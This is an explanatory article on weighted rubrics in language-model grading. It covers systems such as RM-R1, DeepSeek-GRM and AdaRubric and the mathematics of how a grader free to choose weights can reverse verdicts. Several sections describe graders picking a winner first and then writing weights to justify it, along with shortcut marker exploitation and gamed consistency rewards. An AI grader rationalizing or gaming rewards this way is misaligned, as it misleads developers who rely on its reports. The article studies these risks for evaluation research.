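# Rubric weights chosen by the grader, and the room they leave for rationalization

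## Weighted rubrics and the ways their weights are set

In grading by language model, one language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, marks answers written by other models or people. The model that marks is called the grader, though many papers call it a judge. Developers use graders mostly where no ordinary program can settle whether an answer is good. A program can run code against tests or check a number against a known result, but it cannot tell sound medical advice from unsound, or a thorough research report from a padded one. Human experts can, but they are slow and expensive. In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran twelve AI research assistants three times each on LifeSearch, their benchmark, or standard set, of 203 test tasks. Each run had 4,014 separate requirements to check, so a grader made about 144,500 small decisions in total.

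A list of such requirements is called a rubric, a term from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. A criterion is a single requirement, for instance that the answer give the monthly price of both subscription plans. The criterion score is the grader's mark for one answer on one criterion, which may be pass or fail (1 or 0) or a point on a scale. Chen and colleagues call a rubric holistic if it yields one overall judgment, analytic if it scores several dimensions separately, and atomic if every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition.

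When a grader considers several qualities together, its impression of one tends to affect its marks for the rest. Psychologists call this the halo effect. To avoid it, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) sends each criterion to the grader as a separate request. Separate marks also show which requirements a system keeps failing.

An item is one question or task together with the answer or answers to be graded, and the verdict is the final result. Some graders score a single answer, while others pick the better of two. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these patterns pointwise and pairwise, and notes that a pairwise grader can hardly rate a single answer. Scores convert easily into comparisons. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes marking both answers on the same rubric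 and preferring the one with the higher total, with a tie if the totals match. A preference alone can't be converted into rubric scores, because it doesn't show which criteria decided it.

### The weighted sum

Most rubric systems turn criterion scores into a total by adding them up, with some criteria counting for more than others. In the notation of Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, slightly simplified, the total for one answer is

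S = Σ w_k v_k

where the sum runs over all K criteria in the rubric. The symbol v_k stands for the answer's score on criterion number k, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The weight w_k is the share of the total that this criterion carries. Weights are never negative and they sum to one, so S lies between 0 (every criterion failed) and 1 (every criterion passed). If a designer prefers raw weights such as 3, 2 and 1, dividing by their sum gives the same thing. Some software departs from this scheme: Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights, which subtract points when the grader detects a specified fault.

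Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect of weights with a question about the capital of France. Answer A gives Paris and nothing else. Answer B names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing line. Suppose the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right city | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Has a heading | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
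| Closes in a friendly way | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Total for A | | | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Total for B | | | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The wrong answer wins by two to one with equal weights. Switching to the unequal weights makes the right answer win without changing any criterion score.

The choice of criteria itself affects the weighting. Yang and colleagues give a second example in which three criteria overlap, so an answer gets credit three times for a single recommendation. Splitting one requirement into three triples its weight without anyone assigning a number. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately allow some of this overlap. Their system deletes criteria with identical wording but keeps near-duplicates, on the view that repetition can signal importance.

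### Weights from people and weights from data

People set fixed weights before grading begins. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes equal weights, 1/K for each of K criteria, as typical of existing rubric graders. Designers who want unequal weights often rely on their own judgment. The developers of RubiSCoT, a system that marks student theses, set its default weights through expert judgment and repeated revision of the rubric. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) later compared those defaults with weights that thesis supervisors gave in a survey.

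LifeSearch uses expert weights on a larger scale. The annotators who wrote its criteria also gave each one a weight between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. The grader receives the question, the report, one criterion and a label marking that criterion as essential or desirable, but not the numerical weight. It answers pass or fail, and the score is then calculated from these answers and the weights.

One report in the benchmark compared two modes of a workflow tool. It passed 14 of 18 criteria (78 percent) but scored only 60.38 percent. The four criteria it failed must have carried almost 40 percent of the weight, an average of about 9.9 percent each, compared with 4.3 percent for those it passed. One of the four required the report to mention that two ways of starting a workflow exclude each other. Wang and colleagues describe four such cases in detail, and in all of them the score is lower than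 the share of criteria passed, because the reports tended to fail the criteria that the annotators weighted most heavily.

When the weights are fixed, the grader can affect the verdict only through its pass-or-fail marks. Those marks can still be wrong: Wang and colleagues tried eleven grader configurations, and even the most accurate agreed with human experts on only 84.25 percent of 402 criteria. A wrong mark affects the verdict more when the criterion has a heavier weight.

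Weights can be learned from answers that people have already marked, by calculating which weights give totals closest to those people's judgments. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions. The raw data contained the teaching assistants' scores and a rubric with 27 pass-or-fail criteria in all, but no weights. A least-squares regression, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error, produced values close to whole numbers. For three of the four questions, these weights accounted for at least 98.5 percent of the variation in the scores. The assistants had evidently followed a points scheme.

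Preferences between two answers can also serve as training data. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses a small neural network that takes each criterion's score and type and outputs one positive weight per criterion. Training penalizes the network whenever the preferred answer fails to outscore the other by a margin. This method requires labelled data, and the network can overfit, learning quirks of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

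Learned weights work with graded scales too. In a worked example from *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written literature surveys, the criterion on open problems and future directions has a learned weight of 0.60. The grader gives a mark of 4.2 out of 5, or 0.84, so the criterion contributes 0.60 × 0.84 = 0.504 to a total between 0 and 1, or 2.52 on the benchmark's five-point scale.

But human evaluators do not always add up weighted scores. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher criterion score never lowers the overall score. A peer reviewer who rejects any paper with a fatal flaw, whatever its other merits, satisfies that assumption, but a weighted sum fits that reviewer's scores badly.

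### Weights that the grader chooses

A grading model can also set new weights itself for each item. This is useful because designers cannot foresee every question, and a criterion like readability may matter a good deal in a travel guide and very little in a proof. How well this works depends largely on what the model has read before it sets the weights.

In blind weighting, the grader sets the weights after seeing the question and perhaps the criteria, but before seeing any of the answers. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write long research reports, uses this method. People fixed four broad dimensions in advance: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. For each task, the grader proposes weights for the four dimensions several times, and the system averages the proposals. The grader then writes detailed criteria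 within each dimension and weights those as well. If depth has a weight of 0.3 and one criterion within it has 0.2, that criterion carries 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of the total. Once all the weights are set, the grader scores the report side by side with a reference report on the same task. The final score is the report's total divided by the sum of both totals, so a report with the same total as the reference gets 0.5.

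In sighted weighting, the grader sets the weights with the answers in view. DeepSeek-GRM, the grader that Liu and colleagues built, comes close to this. It reads the question and all the answers, writes principles for judging them, writes a critique, and then scores each answer from 1 to 10. RM-R1, another grading model, reads both answers, then writes criteria and gives them explicit weights. Reading the answers first is sensible because a criterion that both answers satisfy cannot separate them, and a grader that has read them can concentrate on the points where they differ.

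The danger is that a grader that has read the answers may already favour one. Liu and colleagues saw something similar while preparing training data. For some examples, they put the correct choice in the grader's prompt and had it write principles and a critique. The grader sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Because the researchers deliberately supplied the hint, this does not establish that graders behave the same way when they form a preference unaided. It does show that a model can produce the outward form of an evaluation when the result is already fixed.

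Blind weighting removes part of this danger, because nobody can tailor weights to a preference among answers they haven't read. The grader can still tailor the criterion scores, which they assign after reading the answers.

Some systems fall between blind and sighted rubric-writing. Fu and colleagues have a model write a sample answer, then draw up criteria from the viewpoint of five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator. Each role gives its criteria a weight of 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue or 1 for polish. The model does not use the answers to be graded, though its sample may tilt the rubric towards answers that resemble it. In one example, the request was to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric from a single general-purpose evaluator gave the most weight to listing all the companies, while the rubric from several roles gave the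 most weight to admitting that this is impractical.

People and models can also set the weights together. In one method from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the criteria using a reference answer and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

### Weights that nobody writes down

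Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a sum, which they call implicit aggregation. The grader receives the criteria and their labels, reads the whole answer, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The model may still weight the criteria internally, but an outsider can only estimate those weights by fitting them to many verdicts, much as Rao and Callison-Burch did with the teaching assistants. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, but the explicit sum was easier to interpret and control.

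### What depends on the weights

Graders' scores determine how models rank. LifeSearch ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 63.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 second with 56.1 percent, and both figures depend on the annotators' weights. The scores also shape the models themselves. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the uses of such scores: picking the best of several candidate answers, filtering machine-written training data, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

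In the training method that Fu and colleagues use, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training favors answers according to how far they score above or below the group's average. New weights can reverse the ranking of the answers, so that training encourages different ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with several reward schemes. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 16.7 percent to 19.1 percent with equal weights and to 23.5 percent with weights that a model derived by comparing the criteria in pairs.

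Written weights also serve as an explanation. Anyone who sees that accuracy counted for 60 percent and style for 10 will assume that the verdict was reached that way. This is true for LifeSearch, because a formula computes the score from weights that the grader had no part in setting. But the weights may not explain the verdict when a grader writes them with the answers in view and then writes its verdict as further text. The grader may ignore the weights, or it may have chosen them because they favour the answer it already preferred.

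## Graders that write their own weights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe RM-R1, a family of graders with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters that read a question and two answers and name the better one. Each grader writes its weights, reasons and verdict as one continuous piece of text. They published the instructions, training procedure and sample judgments, so an outsider can see whether and how a grader uses a weight after writing it.

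### What the model writes

The model receives the question, both answers and its instructions together. It first classifies the task as reasoning or chat. Reasoning covers mathematics, coding and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. For these tasks the model solves the problem itself, then checks both answers against its own solution without writing any weights.

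Chat covers open conversation, factual questions, stylistic rewriting and safety. Here the model writes criteria for the question, weights each one by importance, and explains why it chose those criteria and weights. It then compares the two answers on the criteria, quoting or paraphrasing the answers, and names A or B.

This is sighted weighting, and Chen and colleagues' formula for a judgment makes that explicit:

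r(j | x, y_a, y_b) = Π_t r(j_t | x, y_a, y_b, j_<t)

Here x is the question, y_a and y_b are the two answers, and j is the whole judgment. The model writes j one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token j_t depends on the question, both answers and everything written so far, j_<t. So a weight such as "40 percent" already depends on both answers when the model writes it. The verdict comes last and depends on both the written weights and the answers themselves. An answer can therefore affect the verdict through the weights or directly, and the finished text looks the same in both cases.

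The instructions also leave out the criterion scores, v_k, that a weighted sum needs. RM-R1 describes in words how each answer does on each criterion but gives no number, so nobody can recompute the verdict from the judgment.

### What the training rewards

The first of two training stages is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate text from a stronger one. In the main part of their paper, Chen and colleagues describe giving a stronger model the preferred answer and asking for reasoning that justifies the preference. Their appendix describes a more complicated process, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote a first set of judgments. About a quarter of them were wrong, mostly on harder chat tasks. For those, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the original prompt, the failed reasoning and the correct choice, and o3 wrote new reasoning that led to that choice.

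Of the roughly 8,700 examples in the set, about 2,200 came from o3, which had the verdict before it wrote its reasons and any weights. In the other three-quarters, Claude reached the right choice by itself. Training adjusted RM-R1's parameters in the same way for both kinds, making each token of the example more probable, including any that stated weights.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 examples. RM-R1 writes seven judgments of each item, and each judgment gets a reward of +1 if it picks the answer the dataset marks as preferred and −1 otherwise. The training method then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of the seven judgments are right, the average reward is 1/7, or about 0.14, and the standard deviation is about 0.99. Each right judgment then gets a credit of (1 − 0.14)/0.99, or about +0.87, and each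 wrong one gets about −1.15. Training makes every token in a right judgment more probable and every token in a wrong one less probable. A separate penalty keeps the model from changing too much during this stage.

Neither stage has a term for whether the weights support the verdict. A grader could give accuracy 70 percent of the weight, find A more accurate and the answers otherwise equal, and still choose B. If the dataset labels B as the better answer, the grader earns +1, the same reward it would get if its weights supported B.

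Chen and colleagues found a related problem in their data. In one source, which made up about 30 percent of a large preference dataset, the rejected answers always contained a certain formatting marker and the preferred answers never did. A grader could have earned +1 on nearly all of these examples by looking for the marker, whatever reasoning it wrote. The researchers removed the whole source after noticing the pattern, which the reward alone would not have revealed.

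One reply is that training rewards good weights indirectly. If the verdict follows from the weights, sensible weights produce right verdicts more often and earn more credit, so over thousands of items the model should learn to write better ones. Chen and colleagues support this reasoning with a short proof of why imitation alone falls short. It concerns cases in which a superficial feature, such as the number of points an answer lists, conflicts with a sound one, such as accuracy. If 75 percent of judgments are good, and these conflicts occur in 10 percent of good judgments and 40 percent of bad ones, the overall rate is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 17.5 percent. A model that imitates only good judgments meets conflicts just 10 percent of the time, so it has fewer chances to learn which feature to trust. Reinforcement learning also exposes the model to its own bad judgments and penalizes them.

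This is a good reason to expect verdicts to become more accurate with training, but a weaker reason to expect them to follow the written weights. The reply assumes that the weights determine the verdict, which is the point in question. If the model reaches its verdict another way, the same credit reinforces whatever weights appeared alongside a correct verdict. Over time, such a model would write reasonable-looking weights and reach accurate verdicts, with little connection between the two.

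Later work measures the verdict and the reasons separately. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a second model to check how closely a grader's reasons match those of human annotators in meaning. Even a perfect match would not show whether the reasons had determined the verdict.

Chen and colleagues conclude that RM-R1 learns to "faithfully follow its own criteria". Their evidence is a detailed example in which a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A only lists eleven symptoms, while answer B explains seven and recommends seeing a doctor. The 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 gave accuracy 40 percent of the weight, comprehensiveness 30, clarity 20 and helpfulness 10. It wrote that some of A's symptoms were not typical of the disease, and chose B. A comparison model, trained with reinforcement learning but without distillation, gave relevance 40 percent and comprehensiveness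 and clarity 30 each, and chose A.

The example does suggest that distillation improved the choice of criteria. RM-R1 also discussed every criterion it had listed. But it found B better on all four of them, which means that

Σ w_k (v_Bk − v_Ak) > 0

for any set of weights at all. B would have won with the weights in reverse order, or with everything on clarity. An example can test whether weights matter only if each answer wins on some criteria, and this one doesn't meet that condition.

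### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues tested RM-R1 on three sets of answer pairs for which the better answer is known. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench includes subtle errors and misleading differences in style. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of situation. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Grader | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
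|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, from a reasoning model | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, from a chat model | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |

In 2025 these were the best averages among the graders compared, although INF-ORM, which outputs a score without any reasoning, did better on RewardBench, and GPT-4o did better on RMB. Newer graders have overtaken RM-R1. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduced Rubric-ARM, which scored 63.2 on a test unlike its training data, compared with 59.8 for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. *Evaluate generative AI models with an Amazon Nova rubric-based LLM judge*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, reports that an AWS grader scored 88 percent on RM-Bench and 90 percent on RewardBench,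 where it was about level with RM-R1.

The written weights seem to account for little of RM-R1's accuracy. The version with the highest average started from a model that could already reason at length and skipped distillation. In the prompt they print for it, Chen and colleagues request only a final choice of A or B, with no criteria or weights. This shows that a grader of this size can do as well without instructions to write weights. It doesn't show that weights do harm, because this version and the one instructed to write them also started from different models.

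A cleaner comparison used the chat model throughout. With reinforcement learning alone, the model averaged 89.5 percent on RewardBench. Instructions to write criteria and weights raised this to 90.1, sorting the tasks raised it to 90.8, and distillation raised it to 91.4. Criteria and weights together therefore added 0.6 points, but the experiment did not separate their effects. Another grader did worse with rubrics. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested Rubric-RM-4B, a small model trained to grade with rubrics, on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The model scored 56.5 percent without a rubric and 51.3 percent with rubrics it wrote itself.

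### Totals from the model and totals from code

Code can compute a grader's total from the recorded criterion scores and weights, or the model can write an overall score or the name of a winner as its next piece of text. A total computed by code always agrees with the weights, but a verdict written by the model might not. RM-R1 writes all its verdicts this second way.

DeepSeek-GRM also writes its overall scores itself, without code to calculate them within a judgment. Liu and colleagues instruct it to give its principles weights, which it does with the answers in view. Code is used only to sum the overall scores when the system samples several judgments of the same item. With 32 samples, this raised average accuracy across four groups of tests from 67.9 to 71.0 percent.

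In some of the judgments that Liu and colleagues print, the scores do not follow from the weights. In one, the task was to write a short program that generates a number sequence. The grader gave correct calculation 40 percent of the weight and split the rest equally among starting values, program logic and output format. It then scored instruction-following, usefulness, detail and relevance, four general criteria from its prompt that it had not weighted. It gave both programs an overall 8 out of 10, which cannot be derived from the weights.

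Another judgment has weights and scores that seem to point in opposite directions. A user had complained that some cryptocurrency prices were wrong. The first answer admitted to having no live data and explained how to research coins. The second supplied a new table of prices and called them current. The grader wrote these weights, and its analysis said which answer did well on each criterion:

| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
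|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate real-time prices | 30% | weak | good |
| Guidance on analysis | 20% | good | weak |
| Updated table | 15% | weak | good |
| Clarity and structure | 15% | good | weak |
| Risk warning | 10% | present | present |
| Recommended resources | 10% | present | present |

If "good" and "present" count as 1 and "weak" as 0, the first answer totals 55 percent and the second 65, yet the grader gave the first answer 7 and the second 5. These grades could still be consistent with the weights if the first answer was only slightly worse on prices and far better on guidance, but the grader didn't write the finer scores a reader would need to check this.

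The second answer is labeled as preferred in the dataset, so a computed total would have matched the label in this case. It is less clear that this verdict would have been better. A computed total is always consistent with the weights, even when the weights are bad. The second answer gave no source for its prices, and a careful person might well side with the grader's scores over its weights.

Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek-GRM's weights influence its scores. Liu and colleagues examined ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark and found most of the principles sound, but concluded that the weights sometimes caused the error. They based this conclusion on reading the judgments. Establishing it would require changing only a weight and seeing whether the scores moved. Like RM-R1, DeepSeek-GRM received a reward of +1 or −1 in reinforcement learning based only on its final result.

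For each comparison, Amazon's Nova rubric judge writes criteria with numerical weights that sum to one, scores both answers on every criterion, and justifies each score. AWS describes the criteria as tailored to the user's prompt, but the grader receives both answers along with that prompt, so it can see them when it sets the weights. According to the product's documentation, *Rubric Based Judge*, code then converts each score from the 1–5 scale with the formula (score − 1)/4, applies the weights and adds up the results. True-or-false criteria count as 1 or 0.

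AWS treats the preference the grader writes as the final verdict, even when these weighted totals contradict it. It does this "to preserve holistic reasoning". The documentation calls the totals "observability tools", meaning they help users inspect a judgment. Users who prefer the computed result can drop criteria they consider irrelevant and recalculate it without running the grader again.

Published scores also let readers find mistakes in the total, which they could not do with RM-R1's output. In one of AWS's examples, two answers explain photosynthesis. The weights are 0.5 for completeness, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for accuracy, and answer A scores 2, 3 and 4. The documented formula gives 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.425, but the total printed for A is 0.225. Answer B has full marks on every criterion, so it wins either way.

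AWS also trained its grader on more than the final choice. One part of the reward requires the justifications to agree with the criteria, the scores and the verdict. Another requires verdicts to be right more often when the gap between the weighted totals is large than when it is small. AWS describes these aims without formulas, so it is hard to judge how strongly they constrain the grader. They do address the omission in RM-R1's training, but a grader could earn a consistency reward by settling on a winner first and then writing weights and scores to match. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which rewards a question-answering model partly for meeting criteria it has written itself, notes a similar risk that the model could write a few trivial, easily met criteria.

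*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) describes a system that removes that option for the weights. The system is designed to grade agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as booking a hotel through a website. The weighting is blind because a model reads only the task description before it writes five criteria, a weight for each, and a description of what every score from 1 to 5 means. Software checks that the criteria do not overlap, that the weights sum to one and that every score has a description. If a rubric fails twice, the system falls back on a template. It then stores the rubric and reuses it, with the same weights, for every attempt at the same type of task.

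For a hotel booking, the weights were 0.25 for searching precisely, 0.25 for completing the form, 0.20 for recovering from errors, 0.20 for checking the confirmation and 0.10 for avoiding unnecessary actions. A grader scores each step of the agent's work on one criterion at a time, without seeing the weights. Code then combines the step scores and computes the total.

When selecting examples for training other models, Ding requires a minimum score on each criterion as well as a passing total. In one illustration, an agent scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its total of 3.8 is above the pass mark of 3.5, but it is excluded because its reasoning failed to meet the minimum. Grading a typical eight-step task on five criteria takes 40 calls to the grader, compared with one for a direct judgment, but Ding reports closer agreement with human experts.

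The four designs compare as follows:

| Grader | Weighting | Criterion scores | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, chat tasks | Sighted | Not required | The model names a winner |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Sighted | Not required | The model writes an overall score for each answer |
| Nova rubric judge | Sighted | For every criterion | The model names a winner; code computes totals for inspection |
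| AdaRubric | Blind | For every step and criterion | Code computes the total |

AdaRubric's grader still makes one kind of weighting decision after reading the agent's work. Alongside each score it writes a confidence between 0 and 1, which is meant to be low when a step has little to do with the criterion. The code multiplies the score by this confidence before averaging over the steps, and Ding's printed formula does not divide by the confidences afterwards. If two equally important steps both score 5, but one has a confidence of 1 and the other 0.2, their average is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, although neither step has a fault. Low confidence on every step of a criterion therefore reduces its contribution to the total, just as a lower weight would.

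## How far a free choice of weights can change a verdict

Like AdaRubric's confidences, weights can change a total while every criterion score stays the same. The exact limits on how far a change of weights can move a verdict follow from the weighted sum alone. They establish what a grader could do with a free choice of weights, but finding out whether graders actually do it requires data.

### The range of the margin

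Suppose a grader has marked answers A and B on the same K criteria, giving them scores a_k and b_k on criterion number k. The difference d_k = a_k − b_k is positive where A is better. Subtracting B's total from A's gives the margin:

m = Σ w_k a_k − Σ w_k b_k = Σ w_k d_k

A wins if m is positive and B wins if m is negative. Since the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, m is a weighted average of the differences, and an average can't lie outside the numbers that go into it:

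min d_k ≤ m ≤ max d_k

A's weighted score minus B's is highest when all the weight is on the criterion where A does best relative to B, and lowest when it is all on the one where A does worst relative to B. Splitting the weight between those two criteria can give any value in between.

Take an example with three criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
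| Clarity | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Completeness | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Depending on the weights, A's margin over B can be anything from −0.4 to +0.3. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A wins by 0.69 to 0.66. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, B wins by 0.68 to 0.64. Neither set gives any criterion an extreme weight, and many people would accept either one for a general question.

A grader with free weights can make either answer win if each is better on at least one criterion. If answer A is at least as good as answer B on every criterion and better on at least one, A dominates B, and no weights can make B win. B can only tie, and only if the grader gives no weight to the criteria on which A is better. RM-R1's sickle-cell judgment was a case of this kind.

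The economists Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) proved the same result in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* and applied it to the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that ranks countries by their average score for health, education and income. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so its lead holds under any weights. Ireland was behind Canada on health, and moving 5 points of weight to health from each of the other two components puts Canada ahead.

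Of the 15,576 pairs among 177 countries, 69.8 percent kept the same order under any reweighting. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs did. Candidates of similar overall quality tend to lead on different criteria, and a grader choosing between two good answers often faces this situation.

With three or more candidates, an answer that no rival dominates can still lose under every choice of weights. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two criteria. Neither rival dominates the third answer, but with weights that sum to 1, the third always totals 0.4 and one of the other two always totals at least 0.5.

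*Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) searched for the most favourable weights for each of 36 countries in the OECD's eleven-dimension Better Life Index. In the 2014 data, 19 countries could reach first place. Poland rose from 26th under equal weights to first when safety counted twice as much as education and nothing else counted. Germany needed a mixture of six dimensions to rise from 12th to first, and then led by only 0.01 on a ten-point scale. Austria could overtake Switzerland, and perhaps any other single leader, but never all its rivals at once, so it got no higher than second. Chile scored poorly on nearly every dimension and got no higher than 21st.

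### How many weightings favour each answer

In the three-criterion example, completeness does not affect the verdict because the answers score the same on it. A wins when 0.3 times the weight of accuracy exceeds 0.4 times the weight of clarity. Accuracy must therefore have more than 4/3 the weight of clarity, or more than 4/7 of their combined weight.

The possible weightings of three criteria form a triangle, with one corner for each criterion. The weightings that produce a tie form a straight line from the completeness corner to the opposite side. This line divides both that side and the triangle's area in the ratio 4 to 3, so B wins for 4/7 of all weightings and A for 3/7.

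A general formula comes from Farber and Kappeler (2006), in *Betti numbers of random manifolds*, a study of the shapes that chains of hinged bars can take. Applied to weights, it gives the share of weightings for which B wins as

Σ_i Π_(j≠i) d_i / (d_i − d_j)

where the sum runs over the criteria on which B leads, and the differences must all be distinct. B leads only on clarity in the example, so the formula gives (−0.4)/(−0.4 − 0.3) × (−0.4)/(−0.4 − 0) = 4/7, as before.

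Decision analysts call this share the rank acceptability index. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) defines it as the share of parameters that give an option a certain rank. It is not the probability that a grader will choose A, because graders don't draw their weights at random.

The same field has a method for working backwards from a winner to weights. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes the central weight vector, the average of all the weightings that put a given option first. For A, it is 52 percent accuracy, 14 percent clarity and 33 percent completeness. For B, the figures are 19, 48 and 33 percent. Analysts use them to show what someone would have to value to prefer each option. A grader that had already settled on a winner could use the same calculation to find weights that justify the choice, and a reader who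 saw only one of the two sets might find nothing odd in it.

### How much reweighting a verdict survives

A small change of weights may be enough to reverse a close verdict. Let t be the total weight that a grader takes from some criteria and gives to others. Moving one unit of weight from criterion i to criterion j changes the margin by d_j − d_i, which cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest differences. The whole transfer therefore changes the margin by at most t × (max d − min d), and the verdict is safe as long as

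t < |m| / (max d − min d)

In the example, B leads by 0.033 under equal weights, and the score differences on accuracy and clarity, 0.3 and −0.4, are 0.7 apart. The bound is therefore 0.033/0.7, or about 0.048. A wins once more than about 4.8 percentage points of weight move from clarity to accuracy, which brings accuracy to 38.1 percent and clarity to 28.6 percent. With starting weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A leads, but moving about 4.3 points from accuracy to clarity removes that lead.

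Every verdict survives transfers of weight within the bound, and some survive larger ones. For instance, if the criterion that most favours the winner has little weight, the grader must also take weight from other criteria, where removing it reduces the winner's lead less.

*Sensitivity Analysis of Additive Multiattribute Value Models* (Barron and Schmidt, 1988) contains an older version of this calculation that measures the distance between two sets of weights differently. It looks for the closest weights that make two options tie, and one of its measures is the sum of squared changes. By that measure, the nearest tie to equal weights in the example is at about 37.8, 28.4 and 33.8 percent. By either measure, a change of about five points is enough to change the winner, and few people could defend a weight to that precision.

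Changing the weights is less likely to reverse a large margin than a small one. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compares essays by students and by four language models on a Korean writing rubric, then recalculates the scores under other weights and scales. All four models still scored higher than the students, but the order among the models changed.

### A single answer and a pass mark

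A single answer's total is also a weighted average, so it can lie anywhere between the answer's lowest and highest criterion scores. In the example, A's total can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. If the pass mark is 0.7, A fails with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which give 0.69, but passes with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give 0.74.

Pass-or-fail criteria leave the grader even more room. An answer's total is the combined weight of the criteria it passes, so if it passes at least one and fails at least one, a grader who chooses the weights can set the total anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, such a grader could have given the LifeSearch report on workflow modes 5 percent or 95 percent without changing its mark on any criterion, and so could have passed or failed it at will.

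### What narrows the freedom

Weights matter less when criteria rise and fall together, because one answer is then more often better on every criterion. For two criteria without ties, Foster and colleagues show that the share of pairs whose order no reweighting can change is (τ + 1)/2. Here τ is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the two criteria order the same way minus the share that they order differently. Unrelated criteria have a tau of zero, so reweighting cannot change the order of half the pairs. A strong halo effect in the grader would also make criterion scores move together. The weights would then have little influence, but only because the bias had already entered the scores.

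Positive correlations between criteria help explain why equal weights often do well across a whole set of candidates, but McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, warns against being reassured by them. An admissions committee doesn't need weights to choose between a student with high test scores and grades and one with low test scores and grades. The hard cases are students who are strong on one and weak on the other, and among those students the two criteria are negatively correlated. In one of McClelland's two-criterion illustrations, with a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights reproduce only about 12 percent of the variation in the true totals. Likewise, a grader who chooses the weights has the most freedom to change the verdict on the items that are hardest to judge.

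**Limits on each weight.** If every weight must be at least ℓ, the grader can distribute only 1 − Kℓ freely, and the margin runs from

ℓ Σ d_k + (1 − Kℓ) min d_k to ℓ Σ d_k + (1 − Kℓ) max d_k

If each criterion in the example must get at least 20 percent of the weight, the range shrinks from [−0.4, +0.3] to [−0.18, +0.10], so either answer can still win. A can no longer win once the minimum reaches 30 percent, which leaves the grader just 10 percent to distribute. A cap on each weight has to be similarly strict, since A can win under any cap above 36.4 percent.

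Limits on the weights make a larger share of pairs safe when the candidates are further apart. In the Human Development Index, requiring each of the three weights to be at least 25 percent increases the share of safe pairs from 69.8 to 91.8 percent. Among the top ten countries, the same requirement makes 21 of the 45 pairs safe.

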